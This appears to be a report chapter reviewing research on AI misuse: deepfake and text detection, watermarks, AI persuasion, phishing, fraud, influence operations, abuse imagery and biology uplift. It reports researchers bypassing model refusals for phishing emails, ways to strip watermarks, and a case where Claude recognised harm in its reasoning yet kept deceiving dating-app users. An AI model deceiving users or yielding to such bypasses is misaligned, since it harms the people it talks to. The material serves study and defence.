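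Earlier deep learning models could already generate convincing faces. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that untrained people often did no better than chance at telling high-quality fake faces from real ones. Many of these fakes came from StyleGAN2, a GAN published in 2020. Foundation models have mainly extended this realism to other media and made it available to anyone who can type a description.

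### A five-minute conversation

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which one is the person. Judges used to spot language models more than 90% of the time in such tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) repeated the test on newer models, with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers as participants. They analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. Some models received only short instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also told to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the team included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

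| System | Instructions | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 405B | Persona | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 405B | Short | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Short | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Short | 21% |

A judge who can't tell the two apart would choose the machine as the human half the time. Judges chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so they must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Most of them made small talk. Judges did best when they said something strange or typed a well-known jailbreak phrase, but few tried either.

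The persona doubled how often people took GPT-4.5 for a human, so these figures depend on the prompt as well as the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another study in which people took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation, compared with 21% here.

Detection also depends on whether people suspect a machine. In one of the 30 studies reviewed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), people correctly identified their conversation partner 85% of the time if the researchers had warned them that it might be a chatbot, and 52% of the time if not. People who receive an unexpected message usually get no warning. The judges in a Turing test know that one of their two conversation partners is a machine, which makes the result for GPT-4.5 more impressive.

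Practice using chatbots for writing makes people much better at recognising machine-written text, at least in articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired readers to label 300 non-fiction articles as human or machine-written. The machine-written ones came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. Five of the readers often used such models for writing, and their majority vote was wrong about only one article. These five relied heavily on particular words, and still did well when the team had used a model to disguise the text. Chatbots of that generation evidently had a recognisable style that most people had not learned to notice.

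### Voices, pictures and video

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. The median listener said yes to only 11% of pairs from two real people with similar voices, so the clones were imitating particular people fairly well, not just sounding human.

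Another 300 listeners judged whether a single voice was real. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. The clips averaged only about five seconds, and listeners did better with longer ones. Earlier studies of older cloning methods had found accuracies of 70% to 80%. Brief training may not help much. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that it changed listeners' brain responses to generated speech but did not improve their answers.

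Roca and colleagues used an online game in which 12,500 people judged about 287,000 images in August 2024. The players were right 62% of the time. They did worst, with under 50% correct, on GAN faces and on real photographs in which a model had replaced one object. Pictures from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney were easier, perhaps because people had learned to recognise their polished look.

Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* describes a test in which more than 50,000 participants recognised 76% of the generated images and 74% of the real ones. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), the paper on that test, reports that 34% of the people who saw at least ten images got nine or more of the first ten right, a score that guessing would produce about 1% of the time.

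Guo and colleagues showed 524 people faces from three GANs, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5, and found that the newer models' faces were not necessarily harder to identify as fake. Each generator has its own flaws. In the samples the team inspected, no Stable Diffusion or GPT-5 faces had malformed teeth, but more than half of the Stable Diffusion faces had unnaturally smooth skin. Teaching people to look for these flaws improved their accuracy in most cases, and accuracy had not declined significantly when 342 of them took another test five months later.

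Video has changed the most. In *DF26* (2026), Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues used seven recent models to generate five-second clips of a person speaking, and showed them without sound to about 118 student volunteers. The volunteers also judged clips from two collections in which software had altered or animated a real person's face. They identified 52.6% of the fully generated clips as fake, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the clips from the two collections.

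The volunteers labelled 24% of the real clips as fake, so people who saw no difference between real and fake clips would have caught about 24% of the fakes. The paper is therefore not quite right to call 52.6% barely above chance. By that standard, the volunteers could tell most generators' clips from real ones to some extent. The exception was LTX 2.3 when it animated a still image, where they caught 25.2%. Some older fakes were also hard to spot. The volunteers gave the right answer only 40 times out of 84 for face swaps from a collection published in 2020.

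LTX also shows how fast generated video has improved. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips of nature, history and film scenes. The viewers recognised as machine-made 79% of the clips that an earlier LTX model had made from still images, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from text. The two experiments used different scenes, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of LTX's progress.

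Runway tested its own Gen-4.5 model in January 2026. Its paper *The Turing Reel* reports that 1,043 people correctly classified an average of 57.1% of 20 clips, and that over 90% of them "could not reliably distinguish" the model's output from real video. The 90% figure is less informative than it sounds, because Runway counted people as reliable only if they classified at least 15 clips correctly. If everyone had the same 57.1% chance on each clip, about 8% would reach 15 by luck, close to the 9.5% who did. The test therefore gives little sign of a skilled minority, but it was also too short to find one.

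The last column of the table averages accuracy on fake and real items, so guessing gives 50% however suspicious people are.

| Test | Fakes recognised | Real items recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices (Barrington and colleagues) | 61% | 67% | 64% |
| Images (Roca and colleagues) | 63% | 59% | 61% |
| Images (Kellogg Insight) | 76% | 74% | 75% |
| Altered faces in video, CelebDF++ collection (Shykula and colleagues) | 75% | 76% | 75% |
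| Generated video of speakers (Shykula and colleagues) | 53% | 76% | 64% |
| Generated video (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 57% | 64% | 60% |
| Generated video (Runway) | 56% | 58% | 57% |

People also reject real material. The three images that most often fooled Roca's players were all genuine photographs. Players identified the hardest one, which showed American troops in Afghanistan in unusual light, correctly only 12.6% of the time. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 people in which watching realistic AI videos disrupted confidence in the authentic videos that followed.

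Foundation models amplify the risk of fake faces, since GANs could already fool people with them. Machines passing for people in open conversation appears to be a new risk, since ELIZA did so only 23% of the time.

### Software that looks for fakes

Automatic detectors can do much better than people on the kind of fake they were built for. Roca and colleagues report a success rate above 95% for their own image detector, on both real and generated pictures. Detectors become less reliable on other kinds of fakes.

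Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, on new videos. The best detector on these videos had an AUROC of 0.70, down from 0.90 on CelebDF++. If its threshold were set to make the two error rates equal, it would wrongly flag 36% of real videos and miss 36% of fakes. Another detector's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.50, the same as guessing.

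Much of this came from old training data. When the team retrained the best detector on videos from a single newer generator, its AUROC rose to at least 0.93 on three commercial generators that were not in its training data. On a fourth, Kling 3.0, it stayed at about 0.70, and training on a different generator made the average slightly worse. Developers can improve detectors by retraining them, but they have to keep doing so as new generators appear. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that existing detectors also got worse on pictures from the recent models GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2.

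Ordinary handling of a picture also causes detection errors. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), the detector GramNet wrongly flagged about 25% of real photographs, and about 38% after they had been digitised a second time. General chatbots are a poor substitute for dedicated detectors. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) found that three leading chatbots failed to recognise 78% to 95% of videos from OpenAI's Sora as machine-made once the visible watermark was gone.

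A false-positive rate that sounds low can still produce many false accusations. In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 essays are machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the 9,000 human-written ones. It flags 900 essays correctly and 450 wrongly, so one accusation in three is false. At a false-positive rate of 1%, one in eleven would be false.

### Why imitation defeats detection

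Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on every possible detector. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, which is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human text belongs to the set and the probability that a machine text does. TV is 0 if people and the model write every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never write the same text.

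A detector flags some set of texts, so the share of machine texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV:

$$\text{true-positive rate} \le \text{false-positive rate} + \text{TV}$$

The AUROC equals the average true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1. Averaging the right-hand side, capped at 1, gives

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

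With a TV of 0.5, the best possible detector has an AUROC of $0.5 + 0.5 - 0.125 = 0.875$. With a TV of 0.1, the limit is $0.5 + 0.1 - 0.005 = 0.595$, little better than guessing. If a school will accept only 1% false accusations, the first inequality means its detector could catch at most 51% of machine-written essays at a TV of 0.5, and 11% at a TV of 0.1.

The theorem is solid, but it implies that detection will get harder only if TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues offer evidence for this from four sizes of GPT-2. Nobody can measure TV directly over all possible texts, so they sorted the tokens into five groups and compared the sequences of groups in human and machine text. The estimated TV fell as the models grew. But GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was trained only to predict web text. Later training gives chatbots a style of their own, which Russell's readers recognised,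 so TV could grow again. However, a user can ask for a different style, as the slang-using persona showed.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but argue that a detector often sees more than one text from the same source. If the distance for a single text is $\delta$, the distance for a collection of $n$ independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. To reach an AUROC of $\epsilon$, the best detector needs a number of texts on the order of

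$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

so halving the distance means collecting four times as many.

Suppose people use some turn of phrase in 45% of their posts and a model uses it in 55%, with no other differences between their posts. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.1, and a single post is almost no help in telling which wrote it. In 300 posts, a person would use the phrase about 135 times and the model about 165 times. A detector that attributed the posts to the model when the count exceeded 150 would be wrong only about 4% of the time.

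This reply is convincing for a social media company that can examine an account's whole history. It is much less convincing for a teacher with one essay, although a longer text also gives a detector more evidence. The independence assumption can also fail, for instance when a person and a model take turns writing an account's posts.

### Marking text in advance

A developer can avoid the problem by making the model's text differ from human text in a way readers don't notice. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the best-known method. Before the model generates each token, software uses the preceding tokens to seed a random number generator, which puts part of the vocabulary on a "green list". The software then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so they appear more often than they would by chance. The list changes at each position, so no particular word reveals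 the watermark.

To check a text, a program recreates the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model. As *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $g$ is the number of green ones and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The top line is the surplus of green tokens over what chance would give, and the bottom line is the typical size of a chance surplus. For 200 tokens, half the vocabulary green and 140 green tokens,

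$$z = \frac{140-100}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 200}} = \frac{40}{7.07} \approx 5.7$$

About one in 130 million unmarked texts would score this high, if the formula's assumptions hold. A common threshold is 4, which *REMARK-LLM* (2023) equates with a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. Short texts are harder to judge. With the same 70% of green tokens, a 50-token text scores only 2.8. Developers can compensate by favouring green tokens more strongly, but this makes the writing worse.

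*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the real false-positive rate can be higher than the formula predicts. Even at a rate of 3 in 100,000, a service that checked ten million human texts would wrongly flag 300 of them. Someone who learns enough about a watermark can also write text that carries it, making the developer's model seem responsible for that text.

It is easier to make a detector miss watermarked text than to make it flag human text. Rewriting a text, by hand or with another model, replaces many of its tokens and weakens the watermark. The watermark also depends on the developer's software, so anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out. Watermarks are therefore most useful for recognising machine text when nobody is trying to hide its origin.

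### Labels that travel with a file

Pictures and videos can carry a watermark in their pixels, a signed record of their origin, or both. Google puts an invisible watermark called SynthID in Veo 3's videos, and Sora adds a visible one. Runway attaches a record in the C2PA format, which media companies and news organisations also use, but acknowledges that it can fail. For example, a screenshot of a labelled picture is a new file without the record.

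According to *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026), Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated output in a machine-readable form from August 2026. The Act doesn't specify the technique and has broad exceptions, such as for content that a person has reviewed.

Some generators do not label their output, so a missing label does not show that material is authentic. One alternative is to label authentic material instead, for instance with cameras that digitally sign each recording, so that a news organisation could show where its footage came from. This would help most with real photographs that people now dismiss as fake.

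Labels also have to change what viewers believe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which warnings on AI-generated videos raised the share that people recognised from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most people still missed them. It also cites evidence that detectors perform about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the usual test sets. It concludes that reliable detection will probably take several layers of techniques, and that some generated content does harm even when everybody knows it is fake.

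## Persuasion, fraud and abuse with generated content

With earlier deep learning, a scammer or propagandist could make fakes such as a profile photo of a nonexistent person or a face-swap video. Bots could post prepared messages, but people still had to do most of the writing and all of the real conversation. Foundation models can now do much of that work in almost any language.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on accounts the company had banned, gives examples. An operator in Bangladesh wrote a program that requested fake news from Claude in batches of 15 headlines and three full stories, so an extra story cost almost nothing. A Chinese operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants in Syria, writing to them in the regional dialect and translating their replies as they arrived. Members of an Iranian opposition network had an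 AI agent read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts to copy his style. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI.

### How far a conversation moves opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on political persuasion, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in Britain each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade most of them of a position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between the participants the models tried to persuade and a control group that had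 no persuasive conversation.

The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points. They were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the shift.

The team also measured what made the models more persuasive.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
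| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different training after pretraining | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of 12 or more possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The small effect of personal information is surprising, because many people worry that models will tailor propaganda to each voter. The second model is more worrying because it raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, which matched an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore get a fairly persuasive model without facing any company's safeguards.

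The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and its accuracy fell as the amount grew. When the newer GPT-4o received the prompt about facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Another model rated the claims, and its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the team told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

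### Debaters and canvassers

A year later, part of the same team compared models with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. These debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen online workers and about 13 for the models.

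Most of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their average rose to 9.7 points, but the gain was too small to rule out chance.

The models' advantage came from speed and length. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. When the team limited the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The advantage might therefore be smaller on the telephone, where long replies take time to hear.

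Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In the last of the 2026 experiments, the models were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But across these experiments, larger effects on attitudes were not associated with larger effects on behaviour, and giving people more information didn't make them more likely to act. Results on opinions therefore can't simply be applied to votes, let alone to fraud.

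### Getting people to listen

In these experiments, researchers paid people to take part in an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to raise the subject itself. They built a chatbot with the usual features, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, it secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It raised the subject only when that seemed natural, such as in a conversation about jobs. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

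Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts were equivalent to changes in support of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The chatbot had few chances to persuade people with its secret arguments. After five weeks, it had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade, even though the team paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. The team then added an economic news story and suggested topics for conversation, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

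Missed opportunities explain only part of the difference, though. If the secret arguments affected only the people who encountered them, the effect on those people was

$$\frac{0.034}{0.60} \approx 0.057$$

standard deviations, still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is evidently less persuasive than a whole argument. Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the team measured its effect immediately, when some of the secret remarks were already weeks old. In a side experiment on views of social media, the effect shrank by 40% in three weeks.

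The experiment is fairly good evidence that a company couldn't quietly change its users' minds about a policy. It isn't conclusive, because the experiment was too small to distinguish a one-point shift from no shift, and one point could decide a close vote if the chatbot had enough users. A company could promote its view more aggressively, but users would be more likely to notice. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok attracted wide attention by inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

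Political campaigns face the same difficulty. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, including the cost of getting the voter to use it, compared with $100 using traditional methods. But campaigns can expand traditional methods much more easily, because a television advertisement also reaches people who would not choose to talk to a chatbot.

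### Phishing emails

A phishing email only has to get someone to click a link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested automated phishing on 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, who expected to receive marketing emails. An agent running on GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person and wrote a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then used the profile to write a personalized email. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the people.

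The table compares the share of recipients who clicked with the results in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment with GPT.

| Emails | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 19–28% | 12% |
| Written by people using expert methods | 69–79% | 54% |
| Written by a model | 30–44% | 54% |
| Written by a model with human methods or editing | 43–81% | 56% |

In 2023 the model did clearly worse than people, and in 2024 another model matched them. The 2024 comparison is imprecise because each group had only about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 73%.

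The comparison also understates how much the model changes. The experts wrote one email about a research project and sent it to everyone in their group, which worked because nearly all of them studied or worked at a university. The same email would presumably do much worse with a random sample of the public. The model wrote a separate email for each person, and could do the same for people outside universities. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the attacker has many targets, though the attacker first has to recover the cost of building the system.

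Safeguards did little to prevent this. The team got past refusals to write the emails with simple changes to the prompt, and the models never refused to research the targets. Models may be more useful for filtering out phishing emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

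Better experiments are hard to run because, as *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) points out, sending such emails to the people they target raises serious ethical problems. The study instead asked participants how suspicious emails looked, which is safer but doesn't measure how many people would click.

### What victims report

The most detailed official figures on AI and fraud come from the United States. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers about a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Of these, 22,364 mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million in losses.

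| Type of fraud | Losses with a reported link to AI | All losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment) | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| All complaints | $893 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

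Criminals use voice cloning in "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative who urgently needs money. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams in 2025, a small amount given the attention they get. There is no separate total for losses to deepfake video, which criminals use in fake celebrity endorsements and, according to the FBI, sometimes in video calls.

The true figures could be much higher, because people can report AI only if they notice it. As the previous section showed, most people do poorly at recognising a cloned voice, and a well-written email doesn't reveal whether AI wrote it. Parts of the count might also be too high, because the FBI's tables list references to AI and so may include people who lost money on a fake investment that merely claimed to use it. Losses are a poor measure of some harms. Extortion had the second-highest number of AI-related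 complaints, 1,764, but accounted for less than $3 million in losses.

The FBI did not count AI-related complaints in earlier years, so these figures can't show a trend. Total losses do show a trend, but AI isn't clearly the cause. Losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and then took three years to double again. Models may well have contributed to the later, slower increase.

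### Friends and lovers who don't exist

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal spends weeks building a relationship online before asking for money, often for a fake investment. This takes a lot of labour, and *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes compounds where trafficked or coerced workers each manage dozens of conversations at once. It also reports a seven-day experiment in which people exchanged messages with a human operator or a language model. Participants trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its requests, compared with 18% for the human. Complying with a request in an experiment is very different from handing over savings, but these scams depend on the same kind of trust.

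In one of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that advertised their members as real people. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played over 4,700 invented members, who exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. Once users had used up their allowance, they had to buy coins to keep talking.

The studio still needed people to reassure users who had become suspicious. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to paid workers, who made live video calls and followed users on social media.

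Refusal training barely helped because the instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing companion, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the payments. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, the model identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users mentioned serious illness, but stayed in character. Anthropic could identify the fraud only by looking at many conversations together.

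### Propaganda without an audience

Anthropic also describes nine influence operations that used Claude. It rates the reach of eight of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (material confined to a single community on one platform) to six. The table lists these eight.

| Operation, as Anthropic describes it | Output or methods | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-government campaign in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts written to look spontaneous | 1 |
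| French advertising agency working for paying clients | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Turkish company targeting Malaysian voters | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| Iranian opposition network | Impersonation of an activist, automated Instagram accounts | 2 |
| Supporter of a party in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories | 3 |
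| Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans, false personas and posts in several languages | 3 |
| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencers, ghost-written testimony for the United Nations | 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a local radio station | 4 |

Operations that published more did not reliably reach more people. The French agency published in about 20 languages, but most of its articles attracted little visible engagement. The highest rating went to a Russian operation that supplied content to a radio station that already had an audience. In the ninth case, staff and contractors of Russian state media used Claude as an editorial assistant. Anthropic matched some of their text to published material, including a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and copy read on air. Models have made propaganda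 easier to write, but the difficulty of writing it was apparently not what had limited its reach.

These ratings are limited evidence. Anthropic can watch an operation while its operators are using Claude, but relies on outside research once the material is public. It banned some operations before they could build an audience, so their low reach is partly due to the bans. It also chose the cases because they were notable, so they may not be typical.

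A single company sees only part of such an operation. Anthropic discovered the Kenyan campaign after a tip from OpenAI, which had noticed similar activity by a returning user. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts and probably used another company's model to make the pictures, because Claude did not generate images. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer would not appear in any company's records.

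### Sexual images of real people and children

A fake sexual image can harm the person in it even if nobody believes it is real. Someone can use it to humiliate or blackmail a classmate who knows it is fake. Labels and detectors are meant to stop people being deceived, so they do little about this harm. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of such images to be considerable.

The best figures on abuse with generated content concern child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, searches for this material online and has it removed. Its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to the charity's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos among them rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate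 thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026).

If the charity counted both years in the same way, the number of still images must have fallen from about 7,000 to about 4,600, and the overall increase came entirely from video, which generators could not produce convincingly until recently. The number of videos rose about 260-fold, from 13 to 3,440, mostly because there were almost none in the first year. The same charity's count of reports containing realistic AI material rose from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

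AI-generated material is still a small share of abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse material in 2025, and about 0.16% of them included realistic AI material. The share is larger for videos. The foundation's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* gives a total of 63,682 criminal videos, and the number of AI-generated videos is equivalent to about 5% of that.

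The AI-generated videos were also more extreme. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*, 65% of them belonged in the most serious category under British law, compared with 43% of the other videos. The charity says criminals now need minimal technical knowledge to make such material, and that the material can harm the children whose likenesses they use.

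These counts include only what analysts found, so they leave out anything that people made and kept on their own computers. They also don't show how many children were affected. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators generate large sets of images of the same child.

This material is already criminal in Britain, and the political debate has moved to the tools used to make it. In a poll published with the March 2026 figures, 82% of British adults said the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. Such a rule could change how companies build new image generators and might remove some services from the market, but it would do much less about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

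### Volume, quality or access

The main change in political persuasion is the quality of the arguments. A model can now argue better in text than nearly anyone a campaign could hire, but campaigns still have trouble getting voters to start the conversation. Influence operations now produce more content, but there is little sign so far that this has brought them larger audiences.

Foundation models have helped phishers mostly by letting them tailor emails to many people with little effort. Experts could already write an email that fooled half its readers, but they could not research and write one for every person on a long list. Voice cloning used to take specialist skill, but is now available through services that cost a few dollars a month. Romance scams have increased in volume because models have replaced some of the people who used to write the messages. These are all old crimes, so foundation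 models amplify the risk rather than introduce it, but no official statistics yet measure the increase.

Wider access to generative models also explains most of the growth in sexual images made without consent, though better video generation has contributed more recently. The evidence of growth is stronger here than for fraud, because analysts can often judge from a video that a machine made it, while a scam victim may never find out that generated content was used.

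## Expert help with cyberattacks and weapons

Unlike sending scam emails, breaking into a well-protected network or making a virus in a laboratory usually takes years of training, and the shortage of people with that training protects everyone else. Foundation models could weaken this protection. They learned from textbooks, research papers, manuals and troubleshooting posts from forums, so they can explain a difficult subject to a beginner and suggest what to try when something fails. As agents, they can also do computer-based work themselves.

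Earlier deep learning systems with dangerous uses were narrow and needed an expert to operate them. In 2022, for example, researchers reported that a drug-discovery model could also propose toxic molecules.

### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the tools available without it. The most reliable way to measure it is to assign people at random to two groups, give both groups the internet, and give only one of them the model. If $p_1$ is the share who succeed with the model and $p_0$ the share who succeed without it, the usual measure is the risk ratio

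$$RR = \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that twice as many people succeeded.

Such trials are slow and expensive, so testers more often give the model a task directly and compare the result with what human specialists can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, grades its short hacking tasks by the experience a person would need, from some technical background to more than ten years in the field. These tests are easy to repeat for every new model. But they measure what the model can do, and a beginner may not know what to ask it or notice when it is wrong.

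For biology, studies of people using models and tests of the models themselves pointed in different directions. The 2023 and 2024 studies that NIST cited found that models gave minimal help beyond a search engine. Most public studies with human participants had only tested planning and looking up information, and the few in real laboratories had at most ten participants or were short. Meanwhile, models began to outscore experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of troubleshooting experiments. Three leading developers added safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, which does not show that a model had helped anybody.

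### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks. Together, the tasks represented making a virus from its genetic sequence, and nobody taught the participants how to do them. Of the participants, 76 could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could use both, including the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters turned off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

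The main measure was the share of people who completed all three central tasks. Before the trial, the team made assumptions about this share, and subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted it in a separate survey.

| | Internet only | Internet and models | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
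| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The result in the last row comes from five successes in one group and four in the other. Two more successes among the people with models would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence against the large effect that forecasters expected, but weak evidence of no effect.

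Results on the individual tasks look somewhat better for the models. When growing human cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended nearly every session. The team also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps come in sequence, so a group that is ahead early in a task will tend to stay ahead, which makes this result less impressive than it sounds.

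After seeing the results, the team combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to language models raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

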